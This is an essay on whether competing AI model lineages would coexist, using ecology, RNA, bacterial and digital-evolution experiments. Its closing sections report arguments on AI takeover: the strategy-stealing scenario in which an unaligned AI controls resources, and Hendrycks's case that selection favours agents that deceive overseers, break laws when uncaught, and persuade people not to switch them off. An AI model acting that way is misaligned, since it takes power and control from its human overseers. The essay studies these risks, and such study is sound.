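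Simha describes the general version of this rule, in which the number of surviving species should match the number of separate resources. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* applies it to early self-copying molecules built from four nucleotides, the chemical units of RNA. Those four resources can support four pairs of complementary strands.

But the limit does not always hold. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs of the limit had all relied on the restrictive assumption that each species' growth rate changes linearly with the supply of resources. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), an article in *Science*, had already warned that "a trite maxim like this" might lead ecologists to neglect important evidence. The number of kinds of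 AI work is therefore only a rough guide to the number of AI lineages that could last.

### What helps a rare lineage

Real competitors are neither identical nor completely separate. Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes two influences on whether they coexist. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits others, so that it recovers when rare. Equalising mechanisms reduce the difference in average competitive strength, or fitness. In the standard model of two competing species, both survive if

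ρ < f₁/f₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ is niche overlap, from 0 for no shared needs to 1 for identical needs, and f₁/f₂ is the ratio of their fitnesses. If overlap is 0.8, the stronger species can be up to 25% fitter without displacing the weaker one. If overlap is 0.99, an advantage of just over 1% is enough to displace it.

A direct test is to make a species rare and see whether it grows faster. *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (2009) reports an experiment that changed species' relative numbers. Growth rates rose when species became rare. The equivalent test for AI models would be to see whether a model that has lost most of its users starts to regain them without having improved.

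Attackers could produce this effect. A criminal who finds a flaw in one copy of a model can use it against every other copy, so the most common model is the most rewarding target. In the earlier example, one lineage grows at 3% a day and the other at 2%. Attacks might reduce each one's daily growth rate by c percentage points multiplied by its share of the population. If c is 2, the growth rates are equal when the faster lineage has 75% of the population and the slower one 25%. If c is 1 or less, attacks never cancel the one-point gap and the faster lineage still takes over. Customers who insist on a second supplier would also help the rarer lineage, but attacks that work equally well on every model would not.

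Separate territories can keep several lineages alive even when one is better everywhere. If a country bars foreign models from its data centres, a domestic lineage needs to beat only its domestic rivals. The ban protects the lineage's survival more than its global share. If hardware grows at 3% a day abroad and 2% at home, the foreign territory goes from having as much hardware as the domestic one to having 99 times as much in the same 460 days.

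Changing conditions are a less reliable way for several lineages to survive. Suppose A grows one point faster than B for 100 days, and B then grows one point faster for the next 100. The ratio of A to B returns to where it started. If A's good periods last even slightly longer on average, A eventually displaces B. For change to preserve both, a rare lineage has to gain more in good times than it loses in bad ones. Many plants do this by producing seeds that survive poor years in the soil. An AI model can be stored as a file at almost no cost, so it could lose every running copy and still return if someone chose to restart it.

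Chance also matters when numbers are small. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* reports simulations of self-copying molecules in which most types coexisted stably when populations were large and replication rates were similar. Kovács and colleagues found that, in a variable environment, a type that grew exponentially could take over without directly excluding the others, because they eventually died out by chance while they were scarce.

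### Copying the winner's strategy

In the cases so far, the slower lineage could not change its growth rate. But a group of people, or an AI agent that can plan, could copy whatever its rival does better. If it copies well enough, their growth rates become equal and selection between them stops.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to a world in which an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human goals, controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. It draws on an argument by Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans as a whole can then expect to keep 99% of the influence.

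The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof in game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. There is no such proof that humans can use an AI's strategies, and the assumption could fail in several ways.

- Copying takes time. If the AI repeatedly finds improvements worth one percentage point of daily growth, and humans need 100 days to copy each one, every delay multiplies the AI's size relative to theirs by 2.7. Five delays would raise its share from 1% to about 60%.
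- Humans want to spend some of what they gain. If they use the AI's strategy but consume a third of the proceeds, they grow at 2% a day instead of 3%, and their 99% falls to half in 460 days.
- Some strategies may be too complex for people to understand. They would need AI systems of their own to carry them out, and those systems would have to gain long-term influence for them while still obeying their short-term instructions. These aims can conflict.
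- AI may be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, than at pursuing what people value on reflection. Then even obedient AI would shift influence towards the people and organisations with the simplest goals.
- Taylor's argument concerns games in which the total to be divided is fixed. In reality a rival can threaten to destroy things, and humans, who need food and breathable air, are easier to threaten than software with backups.

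Under the growth law, equally efficient lineages keep their shares only when p is 1. When p is 1/2 and each lineage's growth is limited by its own numbers, one with 1% and one with 99% both move towards 50%. When p is 2, the larger one takes everything. If 100 groups of equal size compete when p is 2, any small accident at the start can decide which one wins. Each group still has an expected share of 1%, as Taylor's symmetry implies, but that means a 1% chance of having everything. Christiano's conclusion is about expected shares, so even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee that power stays divided.

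Copying can also save a competitor without saving its lineage. A company whose own model is losing customers might switch to running copies of its rival's model, if the rival has published the model or someone has stolen it. The company would keep its machines and income, but its own model's lineage would end.

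## Evolution experiments with RNA and bacteria

Experiments with RNA molecules and bacteria test the theory of competing lineages in a simpler setting, because neither can study a rival and copy its strategy. Both also multiply fast enough for biologists to watch one lineage displace another. Most of the experiments use serial transfer, in which the experimenter lets a population grow, moves a small part of it into fresh supplies, discards the rest and repeats. If a lineage multiplies more slowly than its rivals, its share of the population shrinks in every round.

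### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. It stores its genes on a single strand of RNA, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took the RNA and the replicase out of the cell to find out what would happen if the only demand on the RNA were "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible. They mixed the two with the building blocks of new RNA, waited 20 minutes, and moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube. An RNA lineage therefore had to multiply 12.5-fold in each round to maintain its numbers. Later they shortened the rounds, which further favored the molecules completed first.

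| Transfers | Minutes per round | What happened to the RNA |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | 20 | It could no longer infect bacteria after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, two shorter forms had replaced the full-length RNA. |
| 14–29 | 15 | The two shorter forms persisted. |
| 30–38 | 10 | Both forms became shorter, and by the 38th transfer only one size remained. |
| 39–52 | 7 | The remaining form continued to shrink. |
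| 53–74 | 5 | The final form was 17% of the original length. |

A short strand takes less time to copy than a long one. The mixture produced 2.6 times as much RNA per minute by weight with the final RNA as with the original. Each molecule was 17% of the original size, so the number of new molecules per minute rose by a factor of 2.6/0.17, or about 15. The RNA's chemical composition had also changed, and Mills and colleagues suspected that it now interacted with the replicase more efficiently.

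The virus could not have evolved this way inside a bacterium, because its RNA carries the gene for an essential part of the replicase, and a population that lost this gene would soon have no replicase to copy its RNA. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied purified replicase at the start of every round. The gene only added to the copying time, so strands without it multiplied faster. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, a review of such experiments, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

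Hanson predicted that selection would remove "frills" from emulated minds, and Alexander feared that it would remove everything people value. Spiegelman's RNA instead lost its ability to survive outside the laboratory. Competition had made it extremely good at multiplying but completely dependent on whoever supplied the enzyme. AI agents that competed only on running costs could become similarly dependent on the owners of their hardware, since customers would have no reason to pay extra for agents that could maintain themselves.

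The experimenters also decided what counted as success. In another version described in the same review, Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and was more resistant to the chemical.

### One resource or several

Mills and colleagues started with one kind of RNA and supplied one set of ingredients. *Niche partitioning in the coevolution of 2 distinct RNA enzymes* (Voytek and Joyce, 2009) tested whether more lineages would survive if they had more kinds of resources to choose from. The experiment put two unrelated RNA enzymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction, into competition. Each molecule had to react with a substrate, another molecule in limited supply, before it could be copied.

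With a single substrate, one enzyme or the other died out. With five, each enzyme accumulated mutations that suited it to a different substrate, and the two continued to evolve together in the same mixture. One reacted with its preferred substrate about 100 times as fast as the other did with its own. The slower enzyme survived because it had its own substrate. It also produced two to three times as many offspring for each parent that reacted.

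Supplying more resources is not enough for competitors to coexist if they all use those resources in the same way. *Competitive exclusion among self-replicating molecules curtails the tendency of chemistry to diversify* (2024) reports an experiment with molecules much simpler than RNA. Ring-shaped molecules stacked into fibres, stirring broke the fibres, and each fragment grew into a new fibre. Growth was exponential because the number of growing ends increased with the number of fibres. The chemists repeatedly transferred 10% of the mixture to fresh building blocks.

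The experiment compared two mixtures, each with two building blocks and three kinds of fibre that had formed largely by chance. In one mixture, all the kinds relied equally on both building blocks, and only one kind survived repeated transfers. In the other, one kind relied more on the first building block and another on the second, and both survived. Although both mixtures had two resources, the number of survivors depended on whether the competitors had specialised. By analogy, a market with hundreds of kinds of AI work could still end up with one lineage if every model were good and bad at the same things.

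### An RNA that makes its own enzyme

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) used an RNA that carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. They supplied the machinery that turns the gene into protein. An RNA that carries the gene is a "host". Copying errors sometimes delete the gene and leave a short strand that the replicase still recognises. This strand is a "parasite", because it multiplies only where a host has made the enzyme. It therefore depends on a rival to survive, unlike anything in the earlier experiments.

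Spiegelman's final RNA would have been a parasite in this system. It could take over completely in 1967 because the experimenters supplied fresh enzyme in every round. Here, a complete takeover by parasites would end all copying, including their own. According to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a review of origin-of-life research, theory predicts this outcome in a well-mixed system, where parasites become more common until no copying enzymes are left.

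Mizuuchi and colleagues avoided that collapse by dividing the mixture into microscopic water droplets in oil. Parasites multiply quickly in droplets that also contain hosts, but they cannot multiply without them. Hosts in droplets without parasites can multiply undisturbed. Every five hours, the researchers diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard, so that they fused and divided at random. They started with a single type of host and completed 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours of copying.

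The population became more diverse. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes the first 120 rounds as an arms race in which new hosts and new parasites appeared in turn. By the end of the experiment there were three host lineages and two parasite lineages. Until about round 190, a host lineage's share of all hosts could swing between undetectable and almost 100%, but for the last 50 rounds or so, every host lineage kept at least 3%. Two repeat experiments also produced several coexisting lineages, but both started with the mixture from about round 75 of the first experiment, so they provide little evidence about whether a fresh start would have had the same result.

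The lineages had also become dependent on one another. At round 120, each of the two hosts present made a replicase that copied its own RNA but not the other host's. By round 228, the replicase of one host, Host 2, copied all five lineages. Mizuuchi and colleagues then restarted the experiment with one RNA isolated from each lineage. The third host soon disappeared, perhaps because it had relied on a rarer RNA that they had not isolated, but the other four lineages lasted for at least 22 more rounds. The team then simulated what would happen if any one of the four were missing.

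| RNA removed | What usually died out as a result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | General parasite, which every host's replicase can copy | The specialised parasite outcompeted it. |
| Host 2 | Specialised parasite | Only Host 2's replicase could copy it. |
| Specialised parasite | Host 1 | Host 2 multiplied slightly faster and displaced it. |
| General parasite | Host 2, then the specialised parasite | Host 1 displaced Host 2, on which the specialised parasite depended. |

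The last two rows are the most relevant to competition between AI lineages. The two hosts needed the same supplies, and either could displace the other if the right parasite was missing. They coexisted because each was relatively resistant to a different parasite, so neither kept an overall advantage. Attacks on the most common AI model could protect a rarer one in a similar way. But the laboratory evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers confirmed only that the specialised parasite disappears without Host 2. When they tried to leave out one of the other RNAs, it soon reappeared, either through contamination or because copying errors had produced it again.

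Related simulations in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* support the same conclusion. A host and a parasite, or two hosts and a parasite, could persist together under a wider range of conditions than networks of hosts alone.

### The same RNA driven to extinction

In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, moved some of the diversified RNA to an automated reactor that diluted the droplets more often. Over 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations, the RNA became less diverse and frequently went extinct.

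Tests on individual RNAs indicated that the lineages disappeared mainly because frequent dilution left too little time for copying. The extinctions seem to have resulted instead from a combination of very competitive parasites and hosts that had become worse at copying. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), a summary of the published study, emphasizes mixing more. The earlier experiment mixed the droplets once every five hours, whereas the reactor stirred them gently and continuously, which made it harder for hosts to escape parasites. As hosts became scarcer, harmful mutations could also accumulate by chance.

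Whichever factor mattered more, parasites don't reliably protect diversity. They protected it when hosts had time to recover between dilutions and places to escape to, but under the faster schedule they helped destroy the whole population. If AI lineages depend on a shared resource that only some of them maintain, the fastest copiers can ruin it for all of them. Competition could then end with no winner, although discussions of it usually assume there will be one.

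### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running test of competitive exclusion is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes his method. Each day, the researchers transfer 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, in which glucose is the limiting food. The bacteria multiply about 100-fold, which takes roughly 6.7 generations, before the glucose runs out. They reproduce without exchanging genes, so each lineage depends on its own mutations. The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive and compare with their descendants.

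Under this routine, a mutant that grows 1% faster than its rivals multiplies about 105-fold a day while they multiply 100-fold. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 200 days. A mutant that grows 10% faster would need about 20 days.

Faster mutants have continued to appear. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe the improvement with a power law, a curve that flattens but never reaches a maximum. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* adds that mutations accumulated at an almost steady rate even as their benefits shrank. After tens of thousands of generations in an unchanging environment, a slightly better strain could still replace any existing one.

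In *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced the bacteria's DNA at intervals of 500 generations. Markov (2017) explains in *Evolution in an unchanging environment* that at least nine of the twelve populations had split into clades, or branches of the family tree, that did not displace each other. With one limiting food and well-mixed flasks, one might have expected each winner to displace the last. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* notes that clades in some populations coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations continued to take over within each clade.

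Competitive exclusion therefore still occurred, but mostly among close relatives. A better mutant replaced the other members of its clade and then stopped spreading. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes a clear example from a separate experiment, in which a new mutation spread rapidly through one of two coexisting lineages. Its share of the whole population then levelled off or fell, although no newer mutation had appeared to stop it. AI models could follow a similar pattern if each developer's new release replaced its predecessor but took few users from rivals.

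### How waste made room for a second lineage

Researchers discovered the best-studied pair of coexisting types by accident, when they noticed that bacteria from one flask formed both large and small colonies. They named the types L and S. The two have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, and no third type has replaced them both.

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* traces this to two biochemical constraints. Bacteria that grow faster on glucose release more acetate, a waste product that other bacteria can eat, and take longer to switch to acetate when the glucose is gone. As the leading type evolves to grow faster, it therefore creates an opening for a slower-growing type that switches quickly.

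The daily routine gives the bacteria two seasons, one with plenty of glucose and one without. *Beware batch culture* argues that these seasons, together with the bacteria's own changes to the medium, favour the evolution of separate types. Spiegelman's RNA had no such opportunity to split into separate types, because it left behind nothing that another RNA could live on and the experimenters moved it to fresh supplies within minutes.

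In another flask, the medium had contained a second resource from the start. This was citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it. They multiplied greatly but did not immediately displace the bacteria that still depended on glucose. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) found that the citrate eaters released other nutrients into the medium and that both types evolved to use them. The bacteria in the flask, whose growth had been limited by a single food, now used at least five.

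These openings can close again. In one of the other populations, two clades coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, each protected from immediate displacement because the outcome of competition depended on how common it was. One clade then gained enough beneficial mutations to drive the other extinct despite this protection, much as an improved lineage A took legal drafting from lineage B in the earlier example.

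The bacterial experiment also suggests that the resources available at the start are a poor guide to how many lineages will survive. Lenski supplied one usable food, but most flasks ended up with more than one clade. An AI economy could likewise create new kinds of work, such as checking the most common model's output or repairing its mistakes. The dominant lineage's success would create a market for a rival if that lineage did this work badly, but the lineage would grow even larger if it did the work well.

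### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bacteria find new niches through random mutation, which can be slow. Every flask contained citrate from the first day, but it took about 31,000 generations for bacteria in any of them to use it in the presence of oxygen. An AI developer can deliberately look for unserved customers and train a model for them within months. A large developer can also look for profitable niches that smaller ones already occupy, which makes existing specialists less safe. Deliberate search could therefore speed up both the appearance of new lineages and the elimination of old ones, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

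RNA and bacteria also cannot plan. Parasitic RNA multiplies until no hosts are left, even though it then dies out too. People, and AI agents capable of foresight, could see the collapse coming and agree to limit their numbers. They could also foresee a rival's growth and sabotage or buy the rival while it is still small.

These experiments have no equivalent of property, which is probably their most serious limit as evidence about power. Glucose goes to whichever cell absorbs it first, and a replicase will copy any RNA with the right sequence. But a company that owns a data centre can refuse to run a program whose owner doesn't pay, or keep an inferior model running at a loss. Parasites that depend on free access would therefore have fewer opportunities, and slower-copying lineages with wealthy owners could survive much longer than slower-growing bacteria.

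The lineages also had no power equivalent to owning the flasks. Host 2's replicase came to copy every other lineage in its mixture, but Host 2 could not withhold the copying or charge for it. The experimenters owned the glucose, the enzymes and the freezer, and they could end any lineage by not transferring it. The number of surviving lineages rose from one to several in most of Lenski's flasks, but this did not reduce the experimenters' control.

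## Evolution experiments with self-copying programs

Researchers who work with self-copying computer programs write the rules of competition themselves, including how programs obtain processor time and which ones the system deletes, whereas chemistry sets many of the rules in experiments with RNA and bacteria. They can change a rule, run the experiment again and count how many lineages remain. Many of these experiments start from a single program, so a lineage here means a lasting branch of that program's descendants.

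### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which memory serves as living space and processor time as energy. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block that no other program can overwrite, but any program can read or run the instructions in it. Programs take short turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that cause errors move up, so old and faulty programs tend to be deleted first. Random copying errors create variation among the programs.

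Ray wrote only one program. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except find its own beginning and end, reserve a block of memory and copy itself there. About 375 copies soon filled the memory.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. A single mutation could change the marker at the start of a program's copying code into the marker for the program's end. The program would measure its length as 45 instructions and copy only those into its offspring. The offspring had no copying code, but it could run the code of an 80-instruction neighbour. The parasite did not directly harm this host, but the two competed for memory and processor time.

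Small size paid because of how Ray shared out the processor. The original program executed 813 instructions to make each copy after its first, or about ten for every instruction copied. At that rate, a 45-instruction parasite would need about 460, so with turns of equal length it could copy itself nearly 1.8 times as often. Ray could also make the length of a turn proportional to a program's size raised to a power s. The work of copying is roughly proportional to size, so

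copies per turn ∝ size^(s − 1)

When s is 0, all turns are equal and a program half as long copies itself twice as often. When s is 1, size doesn't affect how often a program copies itself, and when s is 2, a program twice as long copies itself twice as often. The runs followed this pattern fairly well. Rules that favoured small programs produced many small parasites, and rules that favoured large ones usually produced steady growth, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Under the neutral rule, programs stayed near their original size until at least 178 million instructions had been executed, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800 instructions long.

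Parasites multiplied faster than their hosts but could not replace them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying code. Their failed attempts to find it counted as errors, which moved them up the deletion queue, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts evolved resistance, including programs of 79 instructions that dominated some runs for long periods. Parasites repeatedly failed to invade until a 51-instruction parasite overcame the hosts' resistance. Other hosts evolved a way to capture the processor of any parasite that ran their code and use it to copy themselves. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction and took over the memory.

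Ray then tested how parasites affected how many types survived. He turned mutation off and started with hosts of 20 sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and ran the experiment for slightly longer, 15 host sizes survived along with the parasite. This result agrees with the RNA experiments in which parasites kept rival hosts alive, although Ray describes only one comparison. In freely evolving runs, about a dozen sizes coexisted. Size is only a rough measure of the number of lineages, because programs of the same size can differ greatly.

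### Avida and limited rewards

In Avida, a later system, each program has private memory and can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. Earlier experiments gave the same reward for a problem no matter how many programs solved it. In 2002, Cooper and Ofria made the rewards shrink as programs claimed them, and reported stable ecosystems of programs.

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used this arrangement to test how the supply of rewards affects diversity. They offered nine logic problems, each with its own pool of reward that refilled at a constant rate. The population stayed at 3,000 because every new program replaced one chosen at random. There were no parasites. They ran the experiment 25 times at each of several refill rates spanning six orders of magnitude.

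At intermediate rates, up to six lineages coexisted. In the six-lineage run analysed in detail, each lineage was the heaviest user of at least one resource. A lineage could recover when rare, because few programs were then competing for its rewards. At the lowest rates, the rewards were too small to make solving the problems worthwhile, and the programs relied on a basic allowance. At the highest rate, the fastest-growing specialist dominated.

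Abundance led to less diversity because, when every reward was plentiful, a rare lineage gained nothing from using a reward that others neglected. The only scarce resource was a place among the 3,000, which every lineage needed. AI agents could be in a similar position if they had almost unlimited well-paid work but a fixed number of machines. One lineage could then outbid the rest, as A outbid B in the earlier example.

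The number of lineages could stay stable even as the lineages themselves changed. In *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), researchers reduced Avida populations to as little as one program and found that this did not affect the average number of species in the long run. According to the BEACON Center's account of this work, populations were left to evolve for 500,000 time steps, or about 60,000 generations, and then for as long again. They still had the same number of species and used the same resources, but the species had changed drastically. Similarly, an AI market could support five lineages for decades even if none of the original five survived.

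### When the slower copier wins

The fastest copier doesn't always win if copying is unreliable. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 Avida programs, under conditions that were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

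Wilke and colleagues then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its descendants. Caltech's account of the experiment compares the fast programs to a high, narrow peak and the slow ones to a lower, flatter one, which is why the researchers called the result "survival of the flattest".

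In an invented example of how the advantage switches, one program makes 1.5 copies in the time another makes one. Each mutation has an 80% chance of disabling a copy of the fast program and a 40% chance of disabling a copy of the slow one. If mutations occur independently at an average of m per copy, the fraction of copies that work is e^(−0.8m) for the fast program and e^(−0.4m) for the slow one.

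| Average mutations per copy | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Mutation may also have killed whole communities in Tierra. Programs made about one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an 80-instruction program made at most about one error every 12 copies. A 1,000-instruction program would have made one every 1 to 2.5 copies. Two communities died out after their programs had grown to roughly this length, and Ray suspected that hardly any of the programs could still reproduce accurately.

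This protection for slower lineages would rarely apply to AI models, because computers copy model files almost perfectly. It could matter more if agents modified themselves or trained their own successors, since a model that stayed useful after careless changes might outlast a faster but more fragile one.

### Copiers that arose from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers started with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. In each round, the researchers joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then split it back into two strings. The programming language included instructions for copying and changing bytes, so one string could overwrite the other. The researchers set no goal and deleted no strings. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying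 programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

The first copier to appear did not necessarily take over. When the researchers planted a working copier among random strings, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. A lone copier could easily end up second in a pair, where the code in front might destroy it. In one run the researchers traced closely, the first copier appeared in round 2,355. It could not tolerate zeros in the code, and after zeros spread through the memory, a new family of copiers took over.

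How far one family could spread before others appeared depended partly on which strings could meet. If a copier doubled its numbers every round and any two strings could meet, it would fill half the memory in 16 rounds. On a grid where strings met only near neighbours, a takeover spread outwards and took much longer, so different variants had more opportunity to coexist. In a grid experiment with another programming language, Forth, one copier quickly filled the whole space, but after 20,000 steps several slightly different copiers were competing and none dominated.

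A much better competitor could displace even distant variants. In grid experiments that used the instructions of the Z80, a real processor, several kinds of copier often formed a community, but copiers that used the processor's more robust memory-copying instructions usually replaced all the others eventually.

The Google team behind this work originally argued that copiers arose mainly because programs modified one another, but it has since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that could detect a single copier before it spread. When programs interacted, a copier appeared after about 5 million had been tested, on average. Uniformly random strings took 29 million, but strings drawn from a mixture richer in useful bytes took as few as 94,000. Random variation could therefore produce copiers at least as well as interaction, although copiers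 could not spread without interaction.

Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions in which programs combined copied pieces of code beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared but no longer took over, so at least in this system, a rule about interactions could prevent dominance.

### Language models in Core War

Programs in Core War, a game from 1984, compete by making each other crash. They share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and can overwrite a rival's code, which Tierra's memory protection prevents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify the programs.

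In each round, the model proposed changes to programs, and a simulator scored the changed programs in battle. The system kept the best program in each of many categories, defined by how many processes a program started and how much memory it used. The round's champion then joined the opponents that later programs had to beat. In a battle among N programs that lasts T steps, each step is worth N/T points, shared equally among the programs still running. In a two-program battle, each program scores 1 if both survive, but if one destroys the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

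Programs evolved against a single opponent were narrow specialists. On average, each defeated or tied with only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs. Kumar and colleagues then did 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written program. Champions from later rounds did better against human-written programs they had not trained against. They also behaved more alike across runs, although their code remained just as varied. This convergence in behavior was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

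These runs cannot show how many lineages would survive in open competition, because the procedure selected one champion per round. But they suggest that counting lineages can overstate diversity. AI developers who test their models against the same rivals and customers might produce models that differ internally but do the same work about equally well, which would make the models less likely to coexist for long.

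Sometimes program A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a loop can keep several lineages alive because none beats all the others. There were 77% fewer loops when new programs had to compete against as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

### How much the designers decided

The number of survivors varied as much between different versions of the same system as between systems.

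| Experiment | How programs got to run | What removed them | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, hosts only | Turns that favoured small programs | Deletion, mostly of old or faulty programs | 8 of 20 sizes |
| Tierra, with a parasite | Same | Same | 15 of 20 host sizes and the parasite |
| Avida, intermediate rewards | Extra time for solving problems | Random replacement by newborns | Up to 6 lineages |
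| Avida, abundant rewards | Same | Same | 1 dominant lineage |
| Random code, fully mixed | Random pairing | Overwriting | 1 family in the run traced closely |
| Random code in Forth, on a grid | Pairing with neighbours | Overwriting | Several related variants |
| Core War with a language model | Equal turns | Crashes in battle, then selection by score | 1 champion per round |

Some of these results follow almost directly from the rules. Ray gave programs equal turns, which made small ones multiply faster, and Avida could support several specialists because its designers offered several rewards that could be used up. Nobody programmed Tierra's parasites or their hosts' defences, but both depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code. The random-code experiments also depended on the choice of programming language. In a language called SUBLEQ, no self-copying programs arose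 after billions of executions, although hand-written ones could take over.

The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of particular rules than about how many AI lineages would survive. Tierra's rule for sharing the processor is especially unlike a market. Every new program got its own turn for free, so a lineage that doubled its share of the population also doubled its share of processor time. The owner of an AI model has to pay for the hardware each additional copy uses. But if a government gave every AI agent a free allowance of computing power, owners could claim more of it by making copies.

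## Selection among today's AI models and agents

Developers and their customers decide which AI models multiply, because a copy runs only while somebody pays for its hardware. Even so, today's models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Some researchers expect competition to favour AI agents that take power from people, while others expect people to keep choosing models the way breeders choose dogs.

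### How competition could hand power to AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an early case for the pessimistic view. He describes how rivalry could lead companies and armed forces to gradually hand decisions over to AI. In his example, a company checks its AI's work closely at first. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate this much lose business to those that do.

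The agents that spread would also tend to have weaker constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent does better whenever breaking the law helps, even if it rarely does so, and competitors copy successful designs. Agents that persuade their overseers not to switch them off would also last longer. Hendrycks therefore thinks it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete it. He adds that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime.

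How strongly competition favours lawbreaking depends on enforcement. If a crime brings in $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the crime is unprofitable on average if the penalty exceeds $10 million. Hendrycks accepts that institutions could counteract selection in this way, but he expects AI agents to become good at deceiving the people responsible for catching them. If he is right, power could pass from companies to their AI agents without any company intending it.

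### Breeding AI and losing control of it

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. Aggressive dogs leave few descendants because their owners put them down or stop them from breeding.

On this view, an animal population is domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models are much more thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and abandon. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

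Domesticated AI can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing. But as long as people control which AI systems are copied, those people hold most of the power that AI brings, whatever they use it for.

A dog breeder can keep a gentle animal that loses every race, but competition may bankrupt a company that keeps a less profitable model. Boudry and Friederich recognise that competing companies can produce results that none of them wants, but they argue that markets need not favour the same traits as blind selection. They compare AI with two other risky industries, nuclear energy and aviation. Their case is most convincing where customers or regulators can see a dangerous trait and punish it. They quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", which would also apply to a developer who cannot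 tell an honest model from one that hides its faults.

They also doubt that AI lineages will stay separate enough for natural selection to work in the usual way. Developers borrow one another's improvements and sometimes replace a whole design at once. A useful idea can then spread to every lineage without one lineage displacing the others.

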